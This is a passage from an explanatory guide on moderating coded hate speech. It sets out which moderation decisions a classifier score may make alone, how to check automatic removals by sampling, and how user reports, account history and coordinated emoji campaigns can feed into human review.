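An appeal also has to let users explain themselves. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had breached the Act. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, one concern was that their appeals did not appear to let users provide explanations. This matters a great deal for coded language, because someone whose post about a real lighthouse has been removed can clear up the mistake in one sentence if the form allows it.

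### Which decisions a score can make

How much a site should rely on a score to make a decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it. The following division would suit most sites.

| Decision | Role of the score |
|---|---|
| The order in which moderators read posts | Can decide alone |
| Asking a writer to reconsider before posting | Can decide alone |
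| Holding a post for a short time until someone reads it | Can decide alone |
| Removing a plainly worded post | Can decide alone in a score range that the site has checked |
| Removing a post because of a coded term, a quotation or a reclaimed word | Can only put the post in a queue |
| Suspending an account or reporting someone to the police | Can only put the case in a queue |
| Rejecting a user's report or an appeal | Should not decide |

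Asking writers to reconsider a post does little harm when the score is wrong, because they can still post it. The Oversight Board has encouraged Meta to explore such prompts for ambiguous posts. The prompt should leave out the score, as the warnings in the commenting software Talk do.

Automatic removal needs the most evidence. Suppose a site wants to remove every post that scores above 0.97. Moderators first read a random sample of 300 recent posts in that range and find none that should stay up. If 1% of the removals were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 posts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true error rate is probably below 1%. The site should repeat the check for each language and for any group whose posts are likely to be wrongly flagged, and again whenever the model changes. Writers still need a way to appeal, because even at a 1% error rate, removing 4,000 posts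 a month would mean 40 mistakes.

Few disguised posts will score that high, so automatic removal won't catch many of them, but it can still help by saving moderators time. In the opening example, if 4,000 of the 16,700 flagged posts score above 0.97, removing them automatically frees about 33 hours a month for posts that need closer reading.

Posts with coded terms belong in a human review queue because their meaning depends on context the score leaves out, such as who is speaking and what they are replying to. So do posts whose original and cleaned versions score on opposite sides of the threshold, and posts for which an LLM moderator answers "can't tell". A person should decide whether to suspend an account because a mistake can cost someone their income. The Oversight Board called for a fair appeals process in its first ruling on account bans, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise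 human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

Moderators who review these posts should know the language and see the whole conversation, including any image or video. Hartmann and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. A site can reduce this bias by hiding the score until the moderator has made a first judgement. A second moderator should handle any appeal. The site can check its moderators' accuracy by occasionally giving them posts that experts have already agreed on.

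### Other signals

Reading posts at random is a slow way to find the hateful ones that score below the threshold. With the higher threshold in the opening example, the system leaves 983,300 posts unflagged, and 3,200 of them, or about one in 307, are hateful. A random sample of low-scoring posts is still useful for estimating how many hateful posts the system misses.

Reviewing user reports is much more efficient than lowering the threshold. Suppose users report 30% of the 3,200 missed hateful posts and 0.2% of the 980,100 acceptable posts that the system left alone. Moderators would receive 960 hateful posts and about 1,960 acceptable ones, so about one in three would be hateful. Lowering the threshold added 21,200 posts to the queue, of which only one in 15 was hateful. Under these assumptions, reviewing reports would find more than two-thirds as many additional hateful posts as lowering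 the threshold, for about a seventh of the work.

This works only if a low score doesn't move a report to the back of the queue. Reports are most valuable when they contradict the classifier, as in the Board's two cases. But people can organise to report someone they dislike, so a large number of reports should lead to earlier review by a moderator, not automatic removal. Reports will also be less useful in a closed group whose members all enjoy the code.

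An account's history can help moderators interpret an ambiguous post. If they have already removed several posts in which a user called people "lighthouses" as an insult, a new post about lighthouses from that user deserves a closer look. The history should include only violations that a person has confirmed. Otherwise, someone whose dialect causes wrongful flags would build up a bad record, which would make the next wrongful flag look more credible.

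Wide reach is another reason for moderators to read a post early, since a mistake about it affects more people. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, says platforms inconsistently enforce their rules against accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hate. It adds that coded hate can also appear in usernames and audio.

Signals that look innocent on their own can be informative together. In an account security example from Meta, a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile together revealed a hijacked account. Coordinated abuse can be similar. One animal emoji under a footballer's photo may mean nothing, but 200 within ten minutes from accounts that have never commented there before are much less likely to be innocent.

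Abuse of footballers tends to surge after matches, so a site can prepare for such campaigns by having extra moderators ready and watching for sudden increases in particular emoji. The Board cites a study of abuse sent to footballers on Twitter in 2020, in which 29% of the racially abusive posts used emoji. Fans of a club with an animal mascot may also flood a page with that animal's emoji after a win, so someone who follows the sport should look at the posts before the site acts on them.
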